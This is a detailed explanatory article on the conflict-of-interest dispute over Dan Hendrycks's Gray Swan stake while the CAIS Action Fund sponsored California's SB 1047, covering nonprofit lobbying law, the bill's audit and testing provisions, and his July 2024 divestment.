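# Conflict-of-interest disputes over the commercial ties of the Center for AI Safety's leaders

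## The Center for AI Safety, its director and the meaning of a conflict of interest

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its director is the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. In July 2024, a lobbying organization linked to CAIS was backing SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, and critics accused Hendrycks of standing to profit from the bill through Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded. He has also advised AI companies for a nominal salary of $1 or $12 a year. Since then, people have argued about what counts as a conflict of interest and how far the public can rely on the advice of people who lead safety nonprofits while holding ties to the industry.

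### CAIS, its money and its director

CAIS dates from April 2022, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile based on its tax returns. In its first year it had five employees, took in $6.66 million and spent about $817,000. By 2024 its revenue had reached $10.2 million and its assets $12.6 million, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* puts its operating budget for that year at around $7.2 million.

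The organization divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. Much of the research consists of tests for AI models. Examples in the Center for AI Safety's year-in-review newsletter, *AISN #45* (2024), include HarmBench, a standard framework for automated red-teaming (deliberately attacking an AI system to find failures before others do), and a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Field-building mostly means supporting outside researchers. CAIS gives them free time on a cluster of 80 A100 GPUs, the specialized chips that large models run on, and by its own count some 350 researchers had used the cluster for 109 papers by the end of 2024. The public knows CAIS best for a one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS now counts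 more than 700 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Most of the center's publicly traceable money came from one foundation. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles grants from tax filings, records $13.0 million from nine grantmakers in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $9.2 million of that in two grants for general support. The roughly $10 million that press accounts credit to Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its giving, is largely the same money. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.5 million, Georgetown University passed on $361,000 as a subaward, and OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research. Cause IQ also lists $909,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate.

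This list is far from complete. Grantable's entries for 2024 add up to about $2.3 million, less than a quarter of CAIS's revenue that year. Impala lists a 2024 grant of more than $1.9 million, larger than any Grantable lists for that year. US charities of this type do not have to name their donors publicly, so the source of most of the 2024 money is unknown.

The board's membership is also unclear. The Center for AI Safety's *About us* page names Hendrycks and his co-founder Oliver Zhang as the leadership and lists no board members. Lucido counts ten officers on the 2024 return, two of them apparently unpaid, but gives only their titles. This gap matters here because the board would normally judge whether a director's outside interests are acceptable.

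Hendrycks founded CAIS after finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Machine-learning researchers know him for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which developers reported their language models' scores for years. He told TIME for a 2023 profile that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor in AI, and that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that killed most or all of humanity. By then he had joined Elon Musk's company xAI as safety adviser, for $1 a year and without shares, an arrangement he said was meant to avoid conflicts of interest. CAIS pays him a normal salary, which was $119,465 in 2022, according to Cause IQ. The executive director's pay was about $321,000 in 2024, up from $221,000 the year before, according to Lucido.

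### Why the lobbying sits in a separate organization

CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income. In return for this subsidy, Congress bars charities from campaigning for or against candidates and from making lobbying a substantial part of their work. Because "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose a numerical test instead. It can then spend 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total limit of $1 million a year.

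On a budget of $7.2 million that formula gives CAIS roughly $510,000. A state-wide fight over a bill can use that up quickly.

Charities that want to lobby beyond their legal limit usually set up a sister organization under section 501(c)(4), which covers social-welfare groups. Donors to such a group get no tax deduction, but it can lobby without a cap so long as the lobbying serves its purpose. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), holding that Congress need not subsidize lobbying.

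The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a group of this kind. It dates from July 2023, according to its first tax return, reproduced by Intellispect. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, explained why it was created in a May 2024 podcast interview, later quoted by the technology outlet Pirate Wires. He said that CAIS was getting many inquiries from policymakers, including Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, and wanted a vehicle for the kind of direct policy work that 501(c)(3)s cannot do. He slightly overstated the restriction, since a charity can lobby within its limits, but the 2024 figures support his practical point. Siviq, a database of nonprofit tax returns, shows that the Action Fund paid $501,237 in lobbying fees that year. Even without staff time, that nearly equals CAIS's whole hypothetical allowance. The Action Fund's revenue rose from $718,870 in 2023 to $3.58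 million in 2024, and the public copy of the return withholds the donors' names.

The two organizations are legally distinct, but Hendrycks leads both. He is the Action Fund's unpaid president and gave the post five hours a week, according to the return. Having a separate legal entity therefore solves the problem of lobbying limits but not conflicts of interest, because he brings any outside interests he holds to both organizations.

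### What counts as a conflict

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers take money from the makers of the drugs they prescribe and test. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993. The US Institute of Medicine adopted much the same definition in its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*. On this account, a professional has a primary duty, such as the welfare of patients or the validity of research, and secondary interests, such as income, promotion or the success of a friend. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will distort her judgement about the primary duty.

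Under this definition, a conflict of interest requires only a risk of biased judgment. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company and prescribes its drug has a conflict of interest even if the drug is the best one for every patient she sees. Saying so describes her position and does not imply that she did anything wrong. The secondary interest, in this case owning shares, is usually not improper in itself. Thompson defines conflicts of interest this way because outsiders cannot see a person's motives, and often she cannot see her own very well, so a rule that required proof of bias would hardly ever apply.

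Someone accused of a conflict of interest therefore does not refute the accusation by saying "I would have said the same thing anyway." That may be true, but the conflict still exists. Critics are also mistaken when they treat a conflict as evidence of corrupt intent.

A definition this wide covers nearly everyone, since anyone with a salary has an interest in keeping it. The Institute of Medicine therefore grades conflicts by how likely the interest is to sway judgement and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood rises with the value of the interest, the closeness and length of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anybody reviews it. Someone who helps to shape a law for a whole industry has wide discretion and affects many people, though legislators do review the result. The value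 of a share in a young company is mostly guesswork.

People also speak of actual, potential and apparent conflicts, and they use the words loosely. A doctor who owns shares in a scanner manufacturer has a potential conflict while her hospital has no plans to buy a scanner, because none of her duties involve that interest yet. The conflict becomes actual when she joins the committee that chooses a new scanner, however she votes. If she sold the shares last year but her colleagues reasonably believe she still owns them, the conflict is only apparent. An apparent conflict can still do damage, because a hospital, like an advocacy group, depends on outsiders trusting decisions they cannot check.

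Money is the easiest interest to regulate because it can be measured and leaves records. Thompson says explicitly that rules concentrate on it for this reason, and that other interests can distort judgement just as badly. Three of these matter for people in Hendrycks's position. The first is loyalty to friends, co-founders or former students. The second is access, since an outside adviser may see a company's plans and speak to its chief executive, and could lose both privileges by criticizing the company in public. The third is reputation, because someone who has vouched for a company's approach to safety looks worse if it fails. A salary of $1 removes nearly all of the financial interest in an advisory post but does not reduce the other three.

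Organizations can also have conflicts of interest. CAIS publishes tests on which OpenAI's models do well or badly, and it has taken a grant from OpenAI's nonprofit. The grant was about 3% of CAIS's revenue in 2024, so its influence is probably weak, but it still creates a conflict under the definition above.

### Four remedies

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. The person states the interest and carries on, and the audience decides how much to discount the advice. Recusal goes further by keeping the person out of decisions the interest bears on, though they keep the interest itself. Divestment requires the person to give up the interest, for instance by selling or surrendering shares, so that they can still make those decisions. Prohibition bars anyone in a given role from having the interest at all, as when a government agency forbids its staff to own stock in the firms they regulate.

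Each successive remedy is more burdensome and depends less on anyone's good faith. Disclosure is easy, but readers rarely know how much to discount a conflicted person's claims. Recusal is practical for a judge, who can hand over one case out of hundreds, but much less so for the head of a small advocacy group, which may spend most of a year on one major bill. Divestment ends the financial interest but not friendships, and it does not remove the conflict from decisions made while the person still held the stake. Prohibition is the most reliable remedy, but it shrinks the pool of qualified people, a serious drawback in a field where many experts have worked for AI companies or started them. Token pay does not fit neatly into this sequence, and it works rather like a divestment made in advance. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in experiments, and the results are less favorable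 to disclosure than its popularity would suggest.

### What US law asks of a charity

Federal tax law deals with conflicts of interest in three places, and all three apply to charities and to social-welfare groups like the Action Fund.

The mildest is a set of questions on Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An organization must state whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether its officers and directors must disclose their interests every year, and whether it monitors and enforces the policy. The tax code does not require such a policy, so an organization can lawfully answer no, but the form is public.

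Schedule L is an attachment for transactions with insiders. According to ProPublica's *Child Safety Network Inc*, an entry on an unrelated charity, it covers loans, grants and business dealings between the organization and its officers, key employees, their families, or businesses in which they hold a controlling interest.

The rule with real penalties is a tax on "excess benefits". An insider who receives more value from the organization than he or she provides, through an inflated salary for example, owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if he or she does not repay the excess in time. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000.

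In its return for 2024, the year of SB 1047, the Action Fund reported a written conflict-of-interest policy, annual disclosure and regular monitoring. Directors, officers and key employees agree to the policy when they join and declare any conflicts, which the organization then handles under the policy. The Action Fund reported no excess benefits, no loans to insiders and no business with insiders, their relatives or firms they control.

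The Action Fund also reported on that return that it had two voting directors, one of them independent. It listed only three people as directors, officers or highly paid staff: executive director Varun Krovi, Calvin and Hendrycks. Krovi and Calvin drew salaries, which disqualifies them as independent under the IRS definition, so the independent director must have been Hendrycks. He could qualify because the IRS test considers pay from the organization and dealings with it, but not stakes in outside companies. The other director was therefore a salaried employee of the group Hendrycks presided over. Unless the policy assigns such cases to somebody else, that employee was the only person on the board who could have ruled on a conflict that Hendrycks declared.

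We could not find a full tax return for CAIS with its answers on conflict policy, insider transactions and excess benefits. Cause IQ, Grantable, Lucido and Impala give its revenue, grants or salaries but leave out those answers. They should be obtainable, because charities must show their returns to anyone who asks.

A charity's tax return can be clean even if its director has a conflict of interest. Suppose the director owns part of a company, the charity supports a law that would bring the company customers, and the charity and company never do business with each other. No money passes from the charity to the director, so there is nothing to report on Schedule L and no excess benefit to tax. Only the charity's conflict-of-interest policy could cover this situation, and the IRS does not require the charity to publish what its officers declared under that policy. The accusation over Gray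 Swan was of this kind, so the Action Fund's clean answers about insider dealings are not evidence for or against Hendrycks.

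## Early 2024: what SB 1047 asked of AI developers and what Gray Swan sold

Whether Hendrycks stood to profit from SB 1047 depends on whether the bill would have given AI developers a reason to buy what Gray Swan sold. The answer depends partly on the bill's wording, which kept changing. LegiScan (2024), a legislation database, lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024. When critics accused Hendrycks in mid-July, the July 3 version was current, and it remained so until August 19.

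### Who drafted the bill

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps develop it and campaigns for it. The CAIS Action Fund was one of three sponsors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. Economic Security contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous supporters of the bill.

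The only first-hand account of the Action Fund's part comes from Nathan Calvin, in a podcast interview that Pirate Wires quoted. Calvin said that Wiener had published a statement of intent in mid-2023 and then asked the sponsors to help flesh it out. By his account, the sponsors gave technical advice, but Wiener and his staff "made the final call on all of the inclusions". Pirate Wires concluded that the Action Fund had effectively written the bill. It produced no drafts or correspondence to support this, but Calvin had an obvious reason to play down his group's role. How much of the wording came from the Action Fund remains unknown.

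Other people also changed the text. The Assembly committee's own amendments in June set 2028 as the year compulsory audits would begin. In August, Wiener said he had worked all year with open-source advocates, the AI company Anthropic and others to refine the bill, CIO Dive reported. But the idea of outside checks predated the June amendments, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee had considered a version in the spring under which the state would accredit third parties to certify that developers were following the rules.

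Hendrycks had enough influence on the bill to have a conflict of interest, whether or not he wrote it, provided that his stake in Gray Swan could have gained from it. His organization advised Wiener, the bill's author, and Hendrycks published a detailed defense of its provisions soon after Wiener introduced it. He testified for it before the Assembly's judiciary committee on July 2, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch.

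### What developers would have had to do

The bill applied to very few models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on July 3, defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. From 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could change the number of operations but not the $100 million. The Assembly committee said in June that the bill concerned models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist".

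The bill also covered some models that a developer made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. The July version set only a computing threshold for these models. The final version added a cost threshold of $10 million, which protected smaller companies from falling under the law as computing became cheaper.

The bill required developers of covered models to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would manage these risks. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. It also had to explain when the developer would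 shut the model down and how its tests accounted for later changes to the model, such as someone removing its safeguards.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept this structure but altered much of the detail:

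| | Version of July 3, 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuned versions of covered models | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
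| Tests | Protocol names specific tests and the results that would suffice | Protocol sets out a testing procedure; developer keeps records of the tests and results |
| Start of yearly audits | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2026 |
| Rules for auditors | Best practices, with state guidance | Best practices, with binding state regulations due by January 1, 2027 |
| Audit report | Goes to the state | Developer publishes a redacted copy; the attorney general can see the rest |
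| Developer's yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance |
| Largest fines | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | The same, but only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat |

The audit clause was the part most likely to be misunderstood, because it had just changed. The June version would have required developers to have a certificate of compliance from 2028 onward, which only auditors accredited by the Frontier Model Division could issue. A small group of approved firms would therefore have controlled whether a model could go on sale. The July 3 amendments deleted both the certificate and the accreditation. Pirate Wires first reported that the division could designate auditors, which was close to the deleted text, and later corrected the article.

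After July 3, any third party could carry out the audit if it followed best practices for auditors. The auditor had to examine whether the developer had complied with the bill's safety duties, list any failures, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor then signed the report, but did not have to certify that the model was safe.

Most of this work resembles a check of a company's books, in which the auditor compares what the company did with what it had promised to do. But the duties under review also included having "reasonable" safeguards and withholding a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Judging compliance with those duties requires some technical knowledge of AI, so an accounting firm would probably have had to hire or consult specialists.

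The August amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its work to an existing state agency. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models remained to approve that agency's regulations. The final text barred people from serving on the board if they had a financial interest in a company it regulated. Like most bills, it had no comparable rule for the groups that sponsored it.

None of these duties took effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted. In his veto letter, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, he argued that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. So nobody earned anything from complying with SB 1047, and the dispute is about what Hendrycks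 could have expected to gain while the bill was in the legislature.

### Gray Swan at its launch

Gray Swan announced itself on July 16, 2024, after working in secret. Hendrycks had founded it with Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's website gave his title as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", which does not show how much time he gave the company or how large a share he owned.

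Gray Swan launched with two products. Shade ran automated red-teaming attacks on a developer's AI model to find its weaknesses. Cygnet was a language model that Gray Swan had hardened against such attacks. A business that wanted a chatbot resistant to misuse could use it instead of another company's model.

Both products grew out of the founders' research. In July 2023, Zou, Kolter, Fredrikson and others published an automated method for finding strings of characters that make a language model ignore its safeguards. In June 2024, the four founders and several colleagues published a defense called circuit breaking. It alters a model's internal representations of harmful content so that the model cannot produce that content, even when an attacker's prompt has stopped it from refusing. The usual defense is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding wordings that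 the training did not cover.

Gray Swan's research also overlapped with the nonprofit's. A page on the company's website, *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*, lists HarmBench and the test of dangerous knowledge that CAIS counts among its own achievements. It also lists MMLU, which Hendrycks created before either organization existed. Work done at a charity therefore helped build a company's reputation. The overlap is not a sign of misconduct, since researchers often work for several institutions and these papers have many authors.

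Gray Swan already had at least one customer, the UK government, which had given it a contract worth about £129,000 (roughly $165,000) to work on safeguards and measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Pirate Wires saw the contract as a way for the company to get close to regulators. The UK had no equivalent of SB 1047, so the contract is also evidence that Gray Swan could find buyers without a law requiring its services.

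### How the bill could have brought Gray Swan money

Gray Swan might have benefited from SB 1047 by collecting fees for audits, by selling testing tools to developers who had to write safety protocols, or by becoming more valuable because investors expected regulation. Critics and defenders often didn't distinguish between these possibilities, although the bill's text supports some much more than others.

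Audit fees are the weakest of the three. Nothing in the July version prevented Gray Swan from offering audits, and its founders had technical knowledge that an accounting firm would have lacked. But the first compulsory audit was more than three years away, a long time for a new company to wait for revenue. Auditing would also have conflicted with the rest of its business, since a firm that sells a developer its safety tests can hardly give an independent opinion on whether those tests were adequate. The July version required an "independent audit" without defining independence, so it might have allowed one firm to do both, but a careful customer would not have hired the same firm for both.

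On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) also wrote that it was not and would not become an AI compliance auditing company, and that its business model was independent of the bill. This was a statement of intent rather than proof, since a company can change its plans. By the time the August amendments moved the first audits up to 2026, Gray Swan had already announced that Hendrycks would give up his stake.

Sales of testing tools are much more plausible. The July version required each protocol to specify tests and the results that would give reasonable assurance of safety. A developer that relied on its model's safeguards would have needed evidence that they withstood determined attacks, and Shade produced that kind of evidence. These duties would also have applied before the audit requirement. Ordinary California statutes take effect on January 1 of the following year, so a developer starting to train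 a covered model in 2025 would have needed a protocol.

Developers would have had good reasons to spend money on this. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million from 2026. A senior executive would have had to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury, and might well have wanted an outside firm's results before signing. The certification also had to give contact details for any third parties the company had relied on to validate compliance, so the bill's drafters evidently expected some developers to seek outside help, although they did not require it.

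The size of this extra demand is harder to judge. Orrick (2024), a law firm, told clients that the bill would impose "substantial compliance obligations". The Assembly committee thought the requirements were not onerous, because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Both could be right, since a company that already tests its models thoroughly might need a lot of new documentation and legal review but not many more tests. In that case the bill would have brought more work to law firms than to Gray Swan.

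Developers could also have done the testing themselves. The largest AI companies had their own red teams, and the July version of the bill required developers to describe their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Relying on a vendor's secret methods would therefore have been awkward, unless the vendor disclosed them or sold the same tool to whoever repeated the test. Gray Swan also had something to lose from its link with the bill, because according to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it, and they were among the few companies it was likely to cover.

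In its statement, Gray Swan said its products were not designed to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, but it did not specifically address the testing requirements. It also said it aimed to serve AI developers of every size. Most potential customers would never have trained a covered model, so SB 1047 would have given them no new reason to buy.

Gray Swan's value could have risen without any sales, because the price of a young company depends on what investors think it might earn, and a new law can change their expectations before it takes effect. In mid-July 2024, investors had reason to think the bill would pass. The Senate had approved it by 32 votes to 1, and two Assembly committees had backed it by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to Plural Policy, which tracks legislation. Foley & Lardner suggested that the bill might serve as a model elsewhere even if California did not adopt it,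 so an investor in Gray Swan could have hoped for demand well beyond California.

This possibility is the hardest to test against the bill's text because it depends on beliefs about future laws, not on any clause. It also matters most for Hendrycks personally because, as a founder, he would have gained mainly through the value of his shares. Audit fees or software sales would have benefited him mainly by raising that value.

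### An illustration of the sums involved

Gray Swan has not published the figures needed to calculate what the bill was worth to the company, so the following estimate is only an illustration, and every assumption in it is open to challenge.

No developer was known to have trained a covered model by mid-2024, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all had the means to do so soon. Suppose these five were the whole market for outside testing prompted by the bill. In the low case, each spends $165,000 a year, about the value of Gray Swan's UK contract. In the high case, each spends $2 million, or 2% of the minimum computing cost of a covered model. Suppose also that Gray Swan wins a third of this market, which would be a good result for a new company, and that investors value it at ten times its yearly revenue. The last row shows the gain to a founder who owns a tenth of the company. Hendrycks's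 actual share is not public.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending per developer | $165,000 | $2 million |
| Spending by five developers | $825,000 | $10 million |
| Gray Swan's yearly revenue from it | $275,000 | $3.3 million |
| Added value of the company | $2.75 million | $33 million |
| Added value of a 10% stake | $275,000 | $3.3 million |

In the low case, the added revenue would pay for one or two engineers. In the high case, it would be a significant source of income for a start-up, but little reason to found one. The gain would matter more to an individual shareholder. Even in the low case, Hendrycks would gain more than twice the salary that CAIS paid him in 2022, although only on paper until he could sell his shares.

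The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because it counts all the spending as a result of the bill. If the developers would have bought half of this testing anyway, every figure for Gray Swan falls by half. The estimate is too low in another respect if other states or countries copied the law, or if smaller developers adopted the same tests because the largest ones used them.

The only public figure for Hendrycks's stake comes from a sympathetic post on Astral Codex Ten, which says he gave up about $20 million in AI company equity in response to the accusations. No published valuation or record of shareholdings confirms it. If the figure is right, sales caused by the bill can explain only part of it. Even in the high case, those sales add $33 million to the company's value, so Hendrycks would have had to own about 60% of Gray Swan for the bill alone to account for $20 million. Most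 of the value would then have come from general demand for AI security, as the company maintained. But if the bill had raised Gray Swan's value by just 5%, a $20 million stake would have gained $1 million.

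## July 2024: the accusation, the replies and the divestment

Fortune (2024) reported that Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 on July 2, 2024, the day legislators planned to vote on it. The public had not yet heard of Gray Swan, which launched on July 16. By the next day, people on X were suggesting that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, and he replied to them there. Brandon Gorrell (2024) made the fullest version of the accusation in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, which Pirate Wires published on July 19. On July 25, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his stake.

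One copy of Gorrell's article is dated June 19, which must be an error because the text mentions the July launch. The copy from Pirate Wires (2024) has the right date. Hendrycks testified before anyone outside the company was likely to know about his stake, but a reader who trusted the June date would think he testified two weeks after a public warning about it.

### What Gorrell alleged

Gorrell's account began with Wiener's first contact with CAIS. CAIS then created the Action Fund, Wiener asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor his bill, and the Action Fund wrote it "in all but name". To Gorrell, Hendrycks seemed deeply involved at each stage. Hendrycks also campaigned publicly for the bill and linked on X to an Action Fund page urging people to contact their legislators. Meanwhile, the company he had co-founded was secretly building tools that developers might need if the bill passed. He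 could therefore profit from a market that he had worked with lawmakers to create.

Gorrell thought the bill could also help Gray Swan because regulators and customers might prefer to deal with a company whose co-founder had helped draft the rules, even if a competitor's product was just as good.

Gorrell also argued that Hendrycks could gain "outsized power over the AI sector" by setting its safety standards and controlling how they were enforced. Gray Swan could have influenced the standards because SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and take reasonable precautions, but it did not list the tests. Developers, auditors and courts would have had to work out what was good enough, and they would probably have started with whatever the leading companies already used. If those companies used Shade, Gray Swan's automated testing tool, then Gray Swan's engineers would in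 practice have decided which attacks a model had to withstand.

The strongest form of the accusation is that Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan, which sold AI safety tests, while he led a charity and a lobbying group that people trusted to give disinterested advice about AI risk. Both groups' credibility helped the bill, which would have required some developers to specify safety tests. This form of the accusation does not depend on the Action Fund having written the bill or Gray Swan having become an auditor. While Gray Swan operated in secret, outsiders could not take his stake into account when they listened to him. Gorrell did not report whether Hendrycks had told Wiener or the committee about the company. If he had not, they would have seen him only as the head of a nonprofit.

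### The two corrections

Pirate Wires later printed two corrections. The first withdrew the statement that the proposed Frontier Model Division could designate auditors, which had been the best support for the idea that Hendrycks might control enforcement. A state agency that approved auditors could have approved a firm with links to the bill's sponsor, but under the July text developers chose their own auditors and the power to sue belonged to the attorney general. The corrected article still included the claim about controlling enforcement.

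The second correction dealt with who had approached whom. Gorrell had relied on a podcast interview with the Action Fund's Nathan Calvin, apparently The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* with Calvin and the policy researcher Dean Ball. In the interview, Calvin said that inquiries from policymakers were part of the reason for creating the Action Fund. After the article came out, he told Pirate Wires that the group was created after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires then revised the article to say that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor. This differs slightly from Calvin's account, in which the request to co-sponsor came before the group existed.

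In either version, the senator made the first approach. Gorrell never claimed that Hendrycks had thought up the bill to find customers for Gray Swan, and neither version would support that. The company's age does not help settle the matter, because the company and the bill took shape at about the same time. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in a regional edition of Forbes, dates Gray Swan's founding to 2023, the year Wiener first published his intentions and CAIS set up the Action Fund.

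### Hendrycks's replies

Gorrell quoted two of Hendrycks's July 17 posts replying to his critics. In one, Hendrycks compared the audits in SB 1047 to the work of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. The audits would cover "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", he wrote, and not "was your testing good enough". In the other, he wrote that offering these audits was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan. He added that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any efforts to offer audits relevant to the bill, at the company or elsewhere.

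He was mostly right about the bill. Brookings also described the requirement in the August 2024 version as a yearly audit of whether the developer had complied with its own safety and security protocol. Although the auditor had to judge whether safeguards were reasonable, most of the job was checking records, and a company that specializes in breaking AI models has no particular advantage at that.

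Gorrell called the replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He argued that a firm like PwC would need data to audit, and that a tool like Shade would first have to collect it. Gray Swan could then earn money from the bill without auditing anyone, by selling the tests that developers wrote into their protocols. Gorrell also pointed out that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, while the company's website listed him as its co-founder. He added that Hendrycks had said only that the company had no present plan to do audits, and had not promised that it never would.

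The point about data is half right. Developers would have needed test results of the kind Shade produces, and auditors would have looked at the records, though the large developers could have tested their models themselves. Gorrell showed that Gray Swan could have sold its tools to developers preparing for an audit, but not that they would have had to buy them.

Even so, he had found the main weakness in Hendrycks's defense. Hendrycks explained in his posts why Gray Swan would not sell audits, but he did not answer the more serious accusation that it would sell testing tools. The complaint about the word "adviser" was also fair. Readers needed to know whether Hendrycks was an adviser or a co-founder, because a co-founder usually owns a good part of the company, while an adviser may have little to gain from its success.

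### Which parts of the accusation hold

Nobody disputes that Hendrycks led the groups behind the bill, spoke for it in public, and had co-founded Gray Swan. Gorrell inferred the financial stake from Hendrycks's title, and the company confirmed it the following week. The bill would plausibly have given a few large developers some extra reason to buy tools like Shade, although how much is guesswork.

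Gorrell did not show that the Action Fund wrote the bill, that Gray Swan's business depended on it, or that the prospect of profit affected anything Hendrycks said. He did not strictly claim the last of these, since he presented the profit as a possibility and ended on a question. But a conflict of interest requires only a risk to someone's judgement, and Hendrycks was advising the public on a law that could have changed the value of his shares. He had an actual conflict, probably a moderate one, until he gave up the stake.

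Later press accounts tended to simplify the argument. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, wrote that critics saw a conflict because the bill would require companies to use auditing tools. SB 1047 required audits and tests but no particular tools, so a market for such tools was possible but not guaranteed.

The charge about power is partly right, though it has less to do with Gray Swan than Gorrell thought. Hendrycks already influenced how developers tested their models, because his nonprofit had helped to create HarmBench and a widely known test of dangerous knowledge. If SB 1047 had become law, developers might well have cited both in their safety protocols, which would have raised his standing in the field even if he had never owned shares in any company. Divesting from Gray Swan could not remove that interest, and probably nothing short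 of leaving the field would have.

### The terms of the divestment

Gray Swan announced on July 25 that Hendrycks would divest his "entire financial stake" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said that it held no position on SB 1047 and that employees who spoke about the bill did not speak for it. It also said it would never conduct audits, whereas Hendrycks had only denied a plan to do so. Neither Gray Swan nor Hendrycks addressed the sale of testing tools.

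Gray Swan said the divestment was meant to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". That wording is too mild, because Hendrycks had a real financial incentive, even if he ignored it.

Gray Swan did not disclose how large the stake was, what it was worth, when he would part with it or who would receive it. Neither the company nor Hendrycks appears to have published these details since. They make a difference to what he gave up and who gained from it:

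- If he sold the shares, he was paid for them and lost only their future growth.
- If he returned them to the company, he got nothing, and the remaining owners, including his co-founders, each came to own a slightly larger part of it.
- If he gave them to a charity, the sacrifice was the same, but the charity would then have an interest in Gray Swan. That would be awkward if the charity was CAIS.

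All three would count as divestment unless a side agreement let him get the shares back. There is no sign of such an agreement, but a one-sentence announcement is not enough to rule it out.

Hendrycks seems to have gone through with the divestment. The July statement only announced a decision, but in November 2024 he told Goldman that he had no equity in Scale AI, a data company he had just begun to advise, "as with other advisory roles". If he was still advising Gray Swan then, the remark covers it too. This is his own word rather than a document, but a false claim would have been very damaging to him, and his former co-founders could easily have contradicted it.

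### Where the figure of $20 million comes from

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, told his readers after the veto that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity because "trolls" had tried to portray it as a conflict of interest. People have mistaken this figure for the value of the Gray Swan stake. After some readers questioned the claim, Alexander added a footnote agreeing that it was confusing. He wrote that the Gray Swan stake was not worth "anywhere near that amount", but that Hendrycks also says he turned down $20 million in equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

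The number refers to an offer from xAI, not Gray Swan, and Hendrycks is the only source for it. It fits with his 2023 statement to TIME that he held no xAI equity in order to avoid conflicts of interest. The date of the offer is not public. If xAI made it when he joined, he turned it down about a year before anyone accused him over Gray Swan, so the refusal was not a response to critics.

For the same reason, the $20 million doesn't show how much of his Gray Swan stake depended on SB 1047. No figure for the stake is public, though Alexander said it was far smaller than $20 million. The company had only just launched, so even its owners could not have been very confident of its value.

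### Sacrifice or damage control

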